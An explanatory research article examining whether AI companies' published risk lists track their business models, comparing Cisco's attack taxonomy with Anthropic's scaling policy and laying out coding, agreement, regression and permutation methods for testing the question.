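# Do companies' public lists of AI risks follow their business models?

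## The claim, the documents and the competing explanations

Some companies that build, sell or use artificial intelligence publish a formal risk taxonomy, which is a list of AI risks sorted into categories. Others discuss the risks across policies, technical reports, stock-market filings and interviews, so readers have to assemble the list themselves. One explanation for why the lists differ is that each firm stresses the risks that suit its business model (what it sells, to whom, and how customers pay) and stays quiet about the rest. Published studies have tested parts of this explanation, but none appears to have tested it directly by scoring many firms on how well the risks they stress fit the products they sell.

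Cisco, which sells networking equipment and security software, published its taxonomy of AI risks in December 2025. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks on AI systems into 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. An objective is an attacker's goal, such as hijacking a model or stealing data through it. The report also lists 25 categories of harmful content, ranging from malware to profanity. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons share one category, and no category covers job losses or the concentration of power.

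Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and sells access to them, has a much shorter list. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has four capability thresholds. One covers models that significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Another covers models that can replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to design new ones. A third covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy to commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The fourth covers the automation of research, above all AI research.

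The companies' products might explain the difference. Cisco sells a tool called AI Defense, which tests customers' AI systems for weaknesses and scans the components they rely on. Cisco was already mapping the tool to its list of risks when it published the list, according to Axios' *Cisco lays out new framework for securing AI* (2025), and it tells buyers that every simulated attack in the product's testing maps to the list. A security manager who accepts the list as a fair account of AI risk already accepts part of the case for the tool. Anthropic sells no defense against biological weapons, but it does sell some of the most capable models in the world, and its list covers dangers that only very capable models pose.

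But part of the contrast comes from the documents' different purposes. Anthropic restricts its policy to catastrophic risks and leaves other concerns to its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts. Cisco's researchers wrote for security teams that need to plan tests. The gap would probably shrink if Cisco's taxonomy were compared with everything Anthropic publishes on security and misuse.

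### Three forms of the claim

The idea that companies' risk lists follow their business models combines three claims. The first is that a firm stresses risks that it says its own products reduce (a remedy match). The second is that it stresses risks that threaten its revenue, customers or legal position (an exposure match). The third is that it leaves out risks that its revenue depends on creating (a self-protective omission).

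Remedy and exposure matches depend on how much emphasis a document gives a risk, which a researcher can measure by mentions, share of text, position or the presence of a binding commitment. Omission depends on whether the company acknowledges the risk at all. In *Unmitigated?*, a study of the public documents of 200 large companies, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) count a risk as acknowledged if any public statement by the company recognises that it exists or is relevant, whether or not the statement describes a response.

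The three forms do not always occur together. Cisco's list is a remedy match with little exposure, because an attack on another company's chatbot doesn't reduce Cisco's revenue and gives that company a reason to buy from Cisco. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models is an exposure match with no remedy, because the dispute could hurt Anthropic's business and nothing Anthropic sells reduces that risk. In October 2026 Anthropic made public its prospectus, the document a company must file before it first sells shares to the public. In it, Anthropic tells investors that the dispute could damage its reputation and lead customers to delay or drop purchases (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*).

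It is harder to interpret a company's failure to mention a risk. Saeri and colleagues found that none of the world's 100 largest listed companies acknowledged power centralization, the concentration of power in those who control advanced AI, although the experts they consulted placed it among the most severe risks. A company with a large share of the market in AI models or the computers that run them may well have omitted it to protect itself. But the 100 also include Saudi Aramco and Walmart, whose revenue hardly depends on concentrating control of AI. Their omission needs another explanation, perhaps that nobody there thought the subject was theirs to address.

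Firms also acknowledge risks that their own plans create. Anthropic concedes in its prospectus, in a passage Nolan quotes, that AI deployed at scale could concentrate power and wealth within and between countries. Its scaling policy lists automated AI research as a danger, and the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets such automation as the core of the business plan presented to investors. The omission claim therefore fails for Anthropic on those two risks, though it may hold on others. The Tufts University dean Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, found one passing mention of overreliance on AI in the prospectus and none of deskilling, the loss of ability in people who rely on a machine. Both may accompany the productivity gains for which customers buy Claude. Researchers therefore have to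 test the omission claim separately for each risk, even within a single document.

### The documents, their readers and the price of a false statement

A responsible-AI statement sets out a company's principles, usually on its website or in its annual report. Its readers may include customers, journalists, legislators and job applicants. De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, collected 75 safety-related documents from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and could not say with certainty whom the companies meant to address. They also found the companies much clearer about shared responsibility for preventing harm than about who would answer for harm that had happened. Vague promises give a court little to test, and how far courts will police companies' statements about safety is an open question. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI. According to the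 California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the complaint alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. These are only allegations, but they show that loose language about safety can lead to a lawsuit.

A usage policy sets out what customers may not do with a model. Customers agree to it, and the company can close their accounts if they break it. When a company names a harm in the policy, it makes customers responsible for avoiding that harm. This concedes less than admitting that the model may cause the harm unprompted. De and colleagues make a similar point about Google's list of prohibited uses, which they read as moving part of the burden of safety onto users.

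A frontier safety framework is a developer's policy that names severe risks, the capability levels that trigger action, and the action itself. Regulators, researchers and rival developers read it closely. Anthropic describes its own framework, the scaling policy, as voluntary, but the law has begun to regulate such documents. California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The act bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about such risks or about compliance with their own frameworks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

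The penalty is small. Amendments cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or roughly $1 million every eight minutes. The damage to a company's reputation from a proven lie would presumably far exceed the fine.

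A model card or system card is published with a particular model and describes its uses, tests, limits and risks. Its readers include developers who build on the model, safety researchers and reporters. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the model's developer can use these cards to meet its duty under SB 53 to publish risk assessments. The law's ban on false statements therefore covers the cards' passages on catastrophic risk, but not those on bias or privacy.

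Companies write securities filings for investors and their lawyers. The most relevant part is the list of risk factors, where securities law requires a company to describe risks to itself or its shares, so the list matches the company's exposure by design. Investors can sue over material misstatements and omissions, which pushes companies to list everything. Anthropic's risk factors run to 69,800 words and Meta's to 15,600, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), a study of American annual reports, found four dominant themes in what companies wrote about AI risk, and three were business risks: legal, competitive and reputational. This is weak evidence of self-interest, because the filings have to cover risks to the business.

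Executive commentary includes interviews, essays, speeches and testimony. It reaches the widest audience and gets the least checking, since most of it is opinion or forecast. Nolan reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Nobody could disprove such a number in time for it to matter. Some critics think such talk works as advertising for powerful products.

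The same company can therefore sound quite different from one document to the next. Mowshowitz complains that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger compared with what Anthropic tells other audiences. Nolan compares it with ordinary prospectuses and is struck that the subject appears at all. Both readings can be right, which is a reason not to compare one firm's filing with another firm's blog.

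### What the firms sell

Five business models cover most of the field, and each suggests a guess about where the lists might bend. These are guesses to test.

Some developers sell access to their models mainly to other businesses. Anthropic is the clearest case. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), investor research that predates the public filing, puts business customers at 80% of its revenue. Such a firm has reason to stress security, reliability and misuse, which worry corporate buyers, and less reason to dwell on how automation affects its customers' staff. It also has to worry about price. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), one chief executive calls the risk that businesses will switch to cheaper models "existential".

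Other firms earn money from consumers, through subscriptions or advertising. More hours of use generally mean more income, so any omissions from their lists would likely concern emotional dependence and the harvesting of personal data. A third group releases open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and earns money in other ways, such as hosting the models or drawing users to its other products. Once a model is released, its developer cannot recall it or monitor how people use it. One would expect these firms to say little about misuse after release, and their closed-model competitors to say a lot.

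Sellers of chips and cloud computing profit from the total amount of computation, regardless of who uses it or why, so energy use and the race between developers are awkward subjects for them. Risks that a company's own products address should be easiest to find on the lists of security and governance software companies, because their sales rise when customers feel more threatened.

Few large companies fit a single description. Saeri and colleagues classed the 100 largest by role, allowing more than one role each: 13 were developers of general-purpose AI, 53 developers of specialised AI, 25 infrastructure providers and 96 deployers. Google, for example, sells advertising, subscriptions, cloud computing and model access, so almost any risk it stresses will match one of its products or threaten some of its income. A match is therefore weaker evidence that the business model shaped the list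 when a company sells many different things.

A company's customer base also affects which documents exist to compare. De and colleagues considered Microsoft for their study but left it out because most of its documents were written for other businesses.

### Other reasons a firm might stress a risk

Expertise is the most obvious alternative to commercial interest as an explanation, since people write about what they know. Cisco employs researchers who study attacks on AI systems. Amy Chang, who leads that work, told Axios that her team found the existing frameworks insufficient, partly because a popular one from the research organisation MITRE did not cover harmful content. But Cisco employs those researchers because it sells security, so a list of attacks fits both explanations.

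The explanations differ on the harms a company's own products cause. A firm that runs a chatbot used by a huge public has better data on overreliance than almost any outsider, so if its list omits overreliance, ignorance is a poor explanation.

Legal duty is another competing explanation. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted frontier AI laws that deal with safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A firm that must assess catastrophic risk will write about it, whatever the firm sells. The law can also discourage disclosure. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a LessWrong post, argues that liability for misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all, especially in interviews and blog posts. Chakravorti notes that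 Anthropic warns investors that its public statements about AI risks could be used against it in court. Such caution would produce the same omissions as a wish to hide the harm.

Imitation would also make lists look alike across firms with different products. Even Cisco's list is partly inherited, since Chang and colleagues built their 25 content categories by merging those in earlier research, datasets, standards and commercial filters. Imitation is harder to identify in frontier frameworks because lawmakers drew on them too. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, two years before California passed SB 53, and the research organisation GovAI writes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that company frameworks of this kind became a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. A developer that now names the same catastrophic risks as its rivals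 may be copying them or complying with a law based on earlier company frameworks.

A company's list of AI risks may also reflect what its founders believed before they had anything to sell. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' returns. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) defines that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Its seven co-founders will together hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters after the share sale, so their convictions could shape company documents for a long time. However, people who worry about AI risks may found a company whose product is meant to address them. The list would then match the product because both came from the founders' beliefs.

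| Explanation | Risks one would expect on the list | Risks one would expect to be missing | Where another explanation fits equally well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial interest | Those the firm's products reduce, or that threaten its revenue | Those its revenue depends on creating | See the rows below |
| Expertise | Those its staff study | Those outside its field, whoever causes them | Remedy match, when the firm sells what it knows |
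| Legal duty | Those the law names, for every firm the law covers | Those the law ignores, or where a wrong statement brings liability | Exposure match, since legal trouble costs money; self-protective omission, since liability rewards silence |
| Imitation | Those already on leading firms' lists | Those no leading firm mentions | Legal duty, where legislators drew on company frameworks |
| Founders' beliefs | Those the founders feared before they had a product | Those they think minor | Remedy match, when they built the product to answer the fear |

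A match between a firm's risk list and its business model settles little on its own, because of the explanations in the right-hand column. Timing helps to tell them apart. If a risk appears in a firm's documents soon after the firm launches a product to address it, commercial interest is the better guess. If the risk appears in every firm's documents in the month a law takes effect, the law is the better guess. Lost sales are more helpful evidence, because it is hard to explain by commercial interest alone why a firm keeps stressing a risk while losing sales over it.

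People and organisations with nothing to sell also emphasise risks or propose remedies that match their own work. Chakravorti built a register of AI harms with the anti-poverty charity Oxfam. Its 103 entries identify who was harmed, and his examples are a person wrongly flagged by a Dutch fraud algorithm, a Polish doctor whose skills eroded and a Kenyan worker labelling toxic content. He proposes that Anthropic publish a statement covering what his register includes and Anthropic's prospectus lacks. Saeri and colleagues recommend that companies report on a standard set of risks, and offer as a basis a catalogue and expert survey from their own research programme. De and colleagues, who work in human-computer interaction, conclude that the public needs toolkits, designed by researchers in their field, for reading safety talk critically. California's attorney general stresses danger to the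 public because his job is to protect it.

Few readers would accuse any of these people of bad faith, and their recommendations may be sound. People almost everywhere focus on what their job covers. A company's list of risks therefore counts against it only if the list matches its business more closely than the lists of universities, charities and governments match their own work, or if it omits the risks that the company's own sales create.

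## Turning documents and business models into comparable data

To test whether firms stress the risks that suit their business, a researcher needs two tables, each with a row for every firm and a column for every risk. One table records how much a firm's documents emphasise each risk, and the other records whether the firm sells something it says reduces that risk. Different people should fill in the two tables without seeing each other's work, so that their expectations can't make the tables look alike. Filling in the tables fairly is harder than comparing them, which takes relatively simple arithmetic.

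### Choosing firms and documents

The right sample depends on the question. Saeri and colleagues took the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 from those ranked 101 to 1,000, which let them estimate figures for all 1,000. This sample works well for questions about big business in general but less well for questions about products, because only four of the 200 companies were primarily developers of general-purpose AI. OpenAI and Anthropic were missing because neither had listed shares when the team drew the sample.

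A study of business models would do better to sample similar numbers of each type of firm: sellers of model access, consumer services, open-weight developers, chip and cloud suppliers, and security vendors. It should also include some universities, charities and government bodies as a baseline for the companies' lists.

The researcher should next decide which types of document count, before reading any. Saeri and colleagues first ran two keyword searches on each company's website and kept up to 80 results per company. The searches found nothing relevant for several companies, so the team retrieved any missing annual reports by hand, which gave every company at least one comparable document. They screened 13,999 search results and ended with 539 documents. They also emailed the companies to ask about missing documents, and 16 replied. Any finding about omission depends on such checks, because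 a firm that seems silent may have discussed the risk in a document nobody found.

They excluded marketing material. This exclusion is essential to a test of remedy matches because a product page for a security tool describes the threat that the tool is supposed to stop. Counting that page as a risk statement would guarantee a match between the company's stated risks and its product.

They also excluded advice telling other companies how to manage AI risks. Applying that rule here might remove Cisco's taxonomy, which Cisco wrote for other firms' security teams. Remedy matches are probably most common in such documents, so it would be better to keep these documents, label them as a separate type, and report the results with and without them.

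### A ready-made codebook or a new one

A codebook defines the categories that coders apply to each passage. The obvious ready-made one is the MIT AI Risk Repository. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) extracted 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and revised an earlier taxonomy until the risks fit. The final version has seven domains divided into 24 subdomains.

The taxonomy's main advantage is that it includes subjects companies may prefer to avoid, such as power centralization, worsening employment, environmental harm and races between developers, so a blank in one of those columns is informative. But blanks are common in everyone's lists. The frameworks that Slattery and colleagues reviewed covered 8 of the 24 subdomains on average, so a company that names eight is about as thorough as the average framework. Only 3% of the frameworks covered the welfare of AI systems.

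Some of the categories fit this question badly. A single subdomain covers cyberattacks, weapons development and mass harm, so a security vendor's warning about malware and Anthropic's warning about biological weapons would get the same code. Copyright has no subdomain of its own, as attacks on AI systems do, even though a copyright lawsuit is one of the clearest ways an AI risk can threaten a developer's revenue. The boundaries are also uncertain. Saeri and colleagues say the subdomains were designed to be mutually exclusive, but Slattery and colleagues write that some risks span several domains. Slattery and colleagues also write that they have not formally tested whether outside coders can apply the categories reliably.

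The alternative is to build the codebook from the documents. Coders go through each text line by line, write down every risk it names, and group similar ones. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) did this with company and government policies and arrived at 314 categories. The resulting categories are closer to the firms' own vocabulary and make finer distinctions.

Drawing the categories from the documents themselves has two drawbacks here. A risk that no document mentions never gets a category, so the data can't show that the whole industry left it out. And firms that write in great detail supply most of the categories. Cisco's 112 subtechniques, for example, would make attacks look like most of AI risk to anyone who counted categories.

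A reasonable compromise is to use the 24 subdomains with a few changes decided in advance, such as separating weapons from cyberattacks and adding copyright. The researcher can then check whether the result holds under the original categories.

### Coding emphasis and measuring agreement

Coders next mark which risks each passage raises. Saeri and colleagues searched their documents for 165 terms and extracted the text around each hit, which produced 7,085 passages. In one, Intel warns that language models could be manipulated into spreading "misinformation, phishing emails, or social engineering attacks". Saeri and colleagues labeled this as fraud and scams, but another coder could reasonably have added disinformation.

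They recorded only whether a company acknowledged a risk, so a firm that names a risk once in a 300-page report gets the same mark as one that gives it a chapter. The share of a firm's risk passages that concern that risk would be a better measure of emphasis, perhaps with a separate mark for a binding commitment.

Even this misses how the firm presents the risk, for instance as something for its users to prevent. Critical discourse analysis, which De and colleagues used, can detect this through a close reading of how wording establishes authority and responsibility. But it produces nothing to count, and different readers may interpret the same passage differently.

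Before relying on the counts, the researcher has to know whether two people working separately would produce the same ones. Raw agreement is a poor guide, because coders who guess will agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each says yes. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level expected by chance.

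*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which two obstetricians judge 20 recordings of fetal heart rate. Both call 6 of them abnormal, both call 11 normal, and they differ on 3, so the observed agreement, p_o, is 17/20, or 0.85. One doctor calls 30% of the recordings abnormal and the other 45%. They would agree by chance on 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.52 of the cases. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.69.

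The correction matters most for rare categories. Suppose two coders check 100 companies for any mention of misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones). Both find it in one company, each finds it in two others that the other coder rejects, and neither finds it in the remaining 95. They agree on 96% of the companies, but two coders who each say yes 3% of the time would agree on about 94% by chance, so kappa is only 0.31. Vanbelle and colleagues recommend looking separately at agreement on the positive cases, which here is 0.33. An omission test depends on the risks that firms seldom mention, so a study should report agreement for each risk as well as one pooled figure.

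Saeri and colleagues had people code a random sample of 500 passages. Kappa between pairs of human coders ranged from 0.43 to 0.72 on whether a passage acknowledged any risk. They measured agreement on which risks a passage raised with Jaccard similarity, the number of risks both coders marked divided by the number either marked. It ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 between humans, so two people typically shared about half to two-thirds of their labels. Errors on that scale blur any comparison with products, so a finding of no relationship may only reflect noisy coding.

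### Using a language model as a coder

Few teams can pay people to read thousands of passages against 24 definitions, so language models now do much of this work. In the same sample of 500 passages, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 agreed with the human coders at least as well as they agreed with one another. Its kappa with them ranged from 0.64 to 0.88, and its Jaccard similarity from 0.51 to 0.76. A human reviewer who could see the model's labels then checked every company's classification on each risk. This check should catch gross mistakes, but seeing the labels may have swayed the reviewer, so the independently coded sample is better evidence of the model's reliability.

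A model can agree well with human reviewers on average and still apply one category wrongly. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a pilot with MIT researchers that compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents. The team chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ran it on more than 950 laws and other governance documents. In the results, "governance failure" was among the most covered risks, but a note on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns readers not to rely on that finding because the model did not interpret the category well enough. Six documents are probably too few to test 24 categories, since some categories will hardly have appeared in them.

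Wording the instructions differently can also change a study's conclusion. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) used different models and prompts to repeat 37 annotation tasks from 21 published social science studies. State-of-the-art models led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of the hypotheses, and smaller models for half. By rephrasing the prompt a few times, the researchers could make almost anything look statistically significant. Statistical corrections helped, but reducing false positives meant missing more real effects.

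A researcher who expects companies to be self-serving could therefore choose a prompt that produces that result, perhaps without noticing. To guard against this, researchers can fix and publish the prompt before seeing the product data, and report how much the results vary across several prompts and models. Using OpenAI's model raised no direct conflict of interest because OpenAI was not among the 200 companies. A study that includes OpenAI should use human coders or another developer's model for OpenAI's documents.

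### Coding what firms sell

A second group of coders works from product pages, price lists and the revenue breakdowns in annual reports. For each firm and risk, they record whether, on the date of its risk documents, the firm was selling a product that it claimed would reduce the risk. A remedy match doesn't depend on whether the product works.

*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) sorts 831 mitigations into four categories, which could help coders describe products consistently. The categories group mitigations by type, not by risk, so someone still has to decide which risk each product addresses. The rule for deciding should be written down before anyone compares the tables.

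The study of 200 companies classified each company only by role. Language-model agents gathered evidence for and against each role, and a person made the decision. You can't tell from a company's role whether it sells a remedy, since one cloud provider may offer a tool for detecting bias and another may not.

The dataset should record a company's exposure to AI risks separately from the risks it lists. Saeri and colleagues compared companies' statements with experts' ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, of how vulnerable each sector is to each risk. This is practical for a large sample, but it gives every firm in a sector the same score. Pending lawsuits or the share of revenue at stake would distinguish a music generator facing copyright claims from a payroll company that faces none. If a company's list of risk factors is among the risk documents, it shouldn't also be used to measure exposure,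 because the same text would then be compared with itself.

Keeping the first group of coders unaware of the products is hard, because many readers and many language models would recognise Google from a paragraph about search even with the names of firms and products blacked out. Blinding will therefore be partial for the best-known firms, and researchers should report this limitation.

### A regression for emphasis

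With both tables complete, the usual way to compare them is a regression, which estimates how much each of several factors contributes to an outcome while holding the others constant. In words, a firm's emphasis on a risk depends on the firm, the risk, whether the firm sells a remedy, how exposed it is and whether the law requires it to report. In symbols, for firm i and risk r:

E_ir = a_i + b_r + βR_ir + γX_ir + δL_ir + e_ir

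E_ir is the emphasis. R_ir is 1 if the firm sells a remedy for the risk and 0 if it doesn't. X_ir is the firm's exposure, L_ir is 1 if the firm has a legal duty to report the risk, and e_ir is what the other terms don't explain.

The firm effect, a_i, captures how much a firm writes about risk in general. Without it, large firms with many products and long reports would produce a spurious match between business models and listed risks. If emphasis is measured as a share of each firm's risk text, this term is unnecessary because every firm's shares add up to 100%. The risk effect, b_r, captures how much firms in general stress a particular risk, whether from fashion, imitation or good reason.

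β is then a double difference. Suppose a security vendor gives 45% of its risk text to cyberattacks and 10% to bias, while firms without a security product give them 25% and 15%. The gap between cyberattacks and bias is 35 percentage points for the vendor and 10 for the others. If the firms are alike in exposure and legal duty, the regression attributes the 25-point difference to the product. A β near zero would mean that firms stress the risks they sell remedies for no more than expected given the firm and the risk.

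The coefficient γ measures how much more emphasis is associated with one more unit of exposure. Saeri and colleagues estimated something similar for the 100 largest companies. They found that companies were 7.4 percentage points more likely to acknowledge a risk for every extra point on their sector's vulnerability rating. This tests only part of the exposure claim, because they measured whether companies acknowledged the risk, not how much they emphasized it, and measured vulnerability by sector.

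The coefficient δ measures the extra emphasis associated with a legal duty. If β is large but falls sharply once the researcher adds the legal term, the law explains the emphasis better than the product does. But δ can be estimated only where the duty differs between firms. The risk effect absorbs the effect of a law that binds every firm in the sample. If a law binds only frontier developers, as California's does, δ also includes the effect of whatever else those developers know or believe about catastrophic risk.

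Testing for self-protective omission requires another variable, which equals 1 when the firm's revenue depends on creating the risk. A negative coefficient on it would support the claim that firms leave such risks off their lists to protect themselves.

Two hundred firms and 24 risks give 4,800 rows, but the 24 rows for each firm aren't independent, because one communications department may have shaped them all. The analysis has to cluster standard errors by firm, or the results will look far more certain than they are.

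### Shuffling the products

With few firms, a simpler test works better. Take four invented firms, each of which stresses two risks and sells a remedy for one.

| Firm | Risks it stresses | Remedy it sells |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cyberattack, bias | Cyberattack |
| 2 | Bias, copyright | Bias |
| 3 | Copyright, cyberattack | Copyright |
| 4 | Cyberattack, misalignment | Misalignment |

All four firms stress the risk that their own product addresses, but some such matches would occur even if products had nothing to do with emphasis. To find out how many, we can keep each firm's stressed risk fixed and assign the four products to the firms in every possible order, which gives 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 arrangements.

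Each firm stresses two of the four risks, so a randomly assigned product matches half the time, and the average arrangement has two matches. Of the 24 possible arrangements, 2 give no matches, 6 give one, 8 give two, 6 give three and 2 give four. One of the two arrangements with four matches is the real one. In the other, Firm 4 keeps its misalignment product because no other firm stresses misalignment, while Firm 1 gets the bias product, Firm 2 the copyright product and Firm 3 the cyberattack product.

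The chance of a result at least as good as the real one is therefore 2/24, or p = 0.083. Many researchers want p below 0.05 before they call a pattern statistically significant, so even a perfect score falls short in a sample this small. With eight firms, two of each kind, and eight matches, p would be 0.004.

The shuffle accounts for risks that many firms stress. Three of the four firms stress cyberattacks, so the cyberattack product usually matches whichever firm it is assigned to, and that match counts for little in the test. Moving each firm's whole set of products together also avoids treating one firm's rows as independent. A real study would have too many arrangements to list, so a computer would draw several thousand at random. The study should swap products only between similar firms, such as those of about the same size and under the same laws. Otherwise the test may detect only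 that Chinese developers and American security vendors differ in many ways.

### Where the comparison can mislead

A risk that every firm names is not evidence of any firm's motives. If all four firms also stressed privacy, and Firm 1 sold a privacy tool instead of its security product, a journalist could accurately write that Firm 1 warns about privacy and sells privacy software. But Firm 1's product would match any of the four lists, so the match would remain after every shuffle.

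Very large firms cause a similar problem on the product side because they sell a remedy for almost every risk. In the regression, such a firm's remedy entries are nearly all ones, so the firm effect absorbs them. Where firms publish the share of revenue that each remedy brings in, replacing the ones with those shares would help. Otherwise the evidence has to come from firms with a narrow range of products, even though readers mostly want to know about the largest firms.

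Matches chosen after the fact are harder to spot. Suppose Firm 4's product is a tool that monitors AI agents. A coder who knows which risks the firm stresses can count the tool as a remedy for either misalignment or cyberattacks, whichever produces a match. When each firm stresses two of four risks, a randomly chosen product tied to one risk matches half the time. If the coder may choose between two risks, it matches five times in six, so four such firms would average more than three matches by luck. The rule linking products to risks must therefore be set before the comparison, and the same rule must apply in every shuffle.

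None of these precautions establishes whether a company's business model shaped its list of risks or the reverse. If Firm 4's founders built their product because they already feared misalignment, that would be reverse causation, and the regression and the shuffle would still give the same result.

Dates can help show whether a product launch affected a firm's risk list. Suppose Firm 4 gave misalignment 20% of its risk text in each of the three years before it launched its product and 22% in the year after, while comparable firms went from 5% to 7%. Both rose by two percentage points, so the launch doesn't seem to have affected Firm 4's emphasis, even if the product fits the list well. The commercial explanation would look much stronger if Firm 4 had gone from 5% to 22% while the others stayed close to 5%.

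Launch dates are imperfect markers, though, because companies plan products months or years ahead and may start describing the problem before they announce the solution. A rise in emphasis shortly before a launch could therefore be early marketing. The date a firm began hiring for the product would be a better marker, where researchers can find it. An acquisition gives a clearer date, since the buyer gets the product all at once, but concern about the risk may have prompted the purchase. An outside event such as a major cyberattack could also prompt both the warning and the product. The best way to check for this is to look at comparable firms without the product, because the attack would have alarmed them too.

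### One company, several audiences

When a study compares firms, unmeasured differences between them could explain the results. Comparing what a single firm tells different audiences removes much of this problem. The best-known example, from outside AI, is Supran and Oreskes's *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (2017), which analysed 187 documents from Exxon, Mobil and ExxonMobil, the company formed by their 1999 merger. The study sorted the documents by how easily the public could see them: 32 internal documents, 72 peer-reviewed publications, 47 other publications and 36 "advertorials", which were paid advertisements in *The New York Times* written like opinion pieces.

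The two researchers set their main codes in advance, based on earlier research on public attitudes. They recorded whether each document acknowledged or doubted that climate change is real and human-caused, and that it is serious. They also recorded doubts that it is solvable. One researcher coded every document, and both independently coded a random sample of 36. They agreed on 89% of the overall positions on whether climate change is real and human-caused. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa corrects for chance agreement, was 0.85.

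Doubt about climate change was often good science in 1980, so Supran and Oreskes didn't treat all of it as misleading. They considered it reasonable to doubt that the world was warming up to 1990, and to doubt that humans were responsible up to 1995. Those are the years when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' scientific body on the subject, first reached each conclusion.

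Among documents that took a position, 83% of the peer-reviewed papers and 80% of the internal documents acknowledged that climate change was real and human-caused. Only 12% of the advertorials did, and 81% expressed doubt. The study used Fisher's exact test to check the difference. Much like the shuffle above, the test gives the chance of a split this lopsided if positions had fallen among the document types at random. That chance was less than one in a trillion for peer-reviewed papers compared with advertorials.

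The figure for internal documents depends heavily on the rule about reasonable doubt. Without it, 61% of those taking a position both acknowledged and doubted human-caused warming, and only 17% simply acknowledged it. Nearly all the internal documents predate 1990, while the advertorials ran from 1989 to 2004, so the two groups differ partly because they come from different periods. The comparison between the advertorials and peer-reviewed papers is stronger because the papers continued throughout the advertising campaign. The overall pattern also held in an analysis of only the documents from overlapping years.

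ExxonMobil raised two objections that would also apply to a study of AI companies. Vijay Swarup, a vice president, argued that the study had covered less than 3% of the available advertorials and had conflated two separate companies, Exxon and Mobil. He cited a critical review that ExxonMobil had paid for. Supran and Oreskes (2020) answered in *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* that at most 4% of the advertorials took any position on climate change. On the second point, they cited a 1983 Mobil report as evidence that Mobil, too, had known about the science.

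In an addendum published the same year, Supran and Oreskes widened their search and examined 1,448 advertisements. Among those from 1989 to 2004 that took a position, 72% expressed doubt, compared with 81% in the first sample, which had therefore exaggerated the doubt somewhat. The contrast with the scientific papers remained. This is a good reason to fix the search rules early and to decide when a subsidiary's statement counts as its parent's. Saeri and colleagues accepted such statements only where the attribution to the parent was clear.

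The ExxonMobil study also includes a small test of omission. It looked for the risk of stranded assets, meaning oil and gas reserves that a company might never be able to sell, and found it in 24 documents of various types but in none of the advertorials. A similar study could look for emotional dependence in a chatbot company's research papers, system cards, investor filings and consumer advertising. It would have to count silence as a result, unlike the ExxonMobil percentages, which leave out documents that took no position.

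A similar study of AI companies would lack two things that Supran and Oreskes had. They could use internal documents published by journalists and ExxonMobil itself, whereas researchers have few from AI companies. Lawsuits such as California's against OpenAI might make more public. Most AI risks also have no equivalent of the climate panel's dates, so it is hard to say when a company's doubt stopped being reasonable. A researcher could show that a company told investors and customers different things about a risk, but would need other evidence to show that either statement was misleading when the company made it.

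## What large surveys of company documents find

Saeri and colleagues found that 32 of the world's 100 largest listed companies publicly acknowledged none of the 24 AI risks in their codebook. They estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none, with a 95% confidence interval from 54% to 70%. Companies acknowledged an average of 2.9 risks in the top 100 and 1.1 in the top 1,000.

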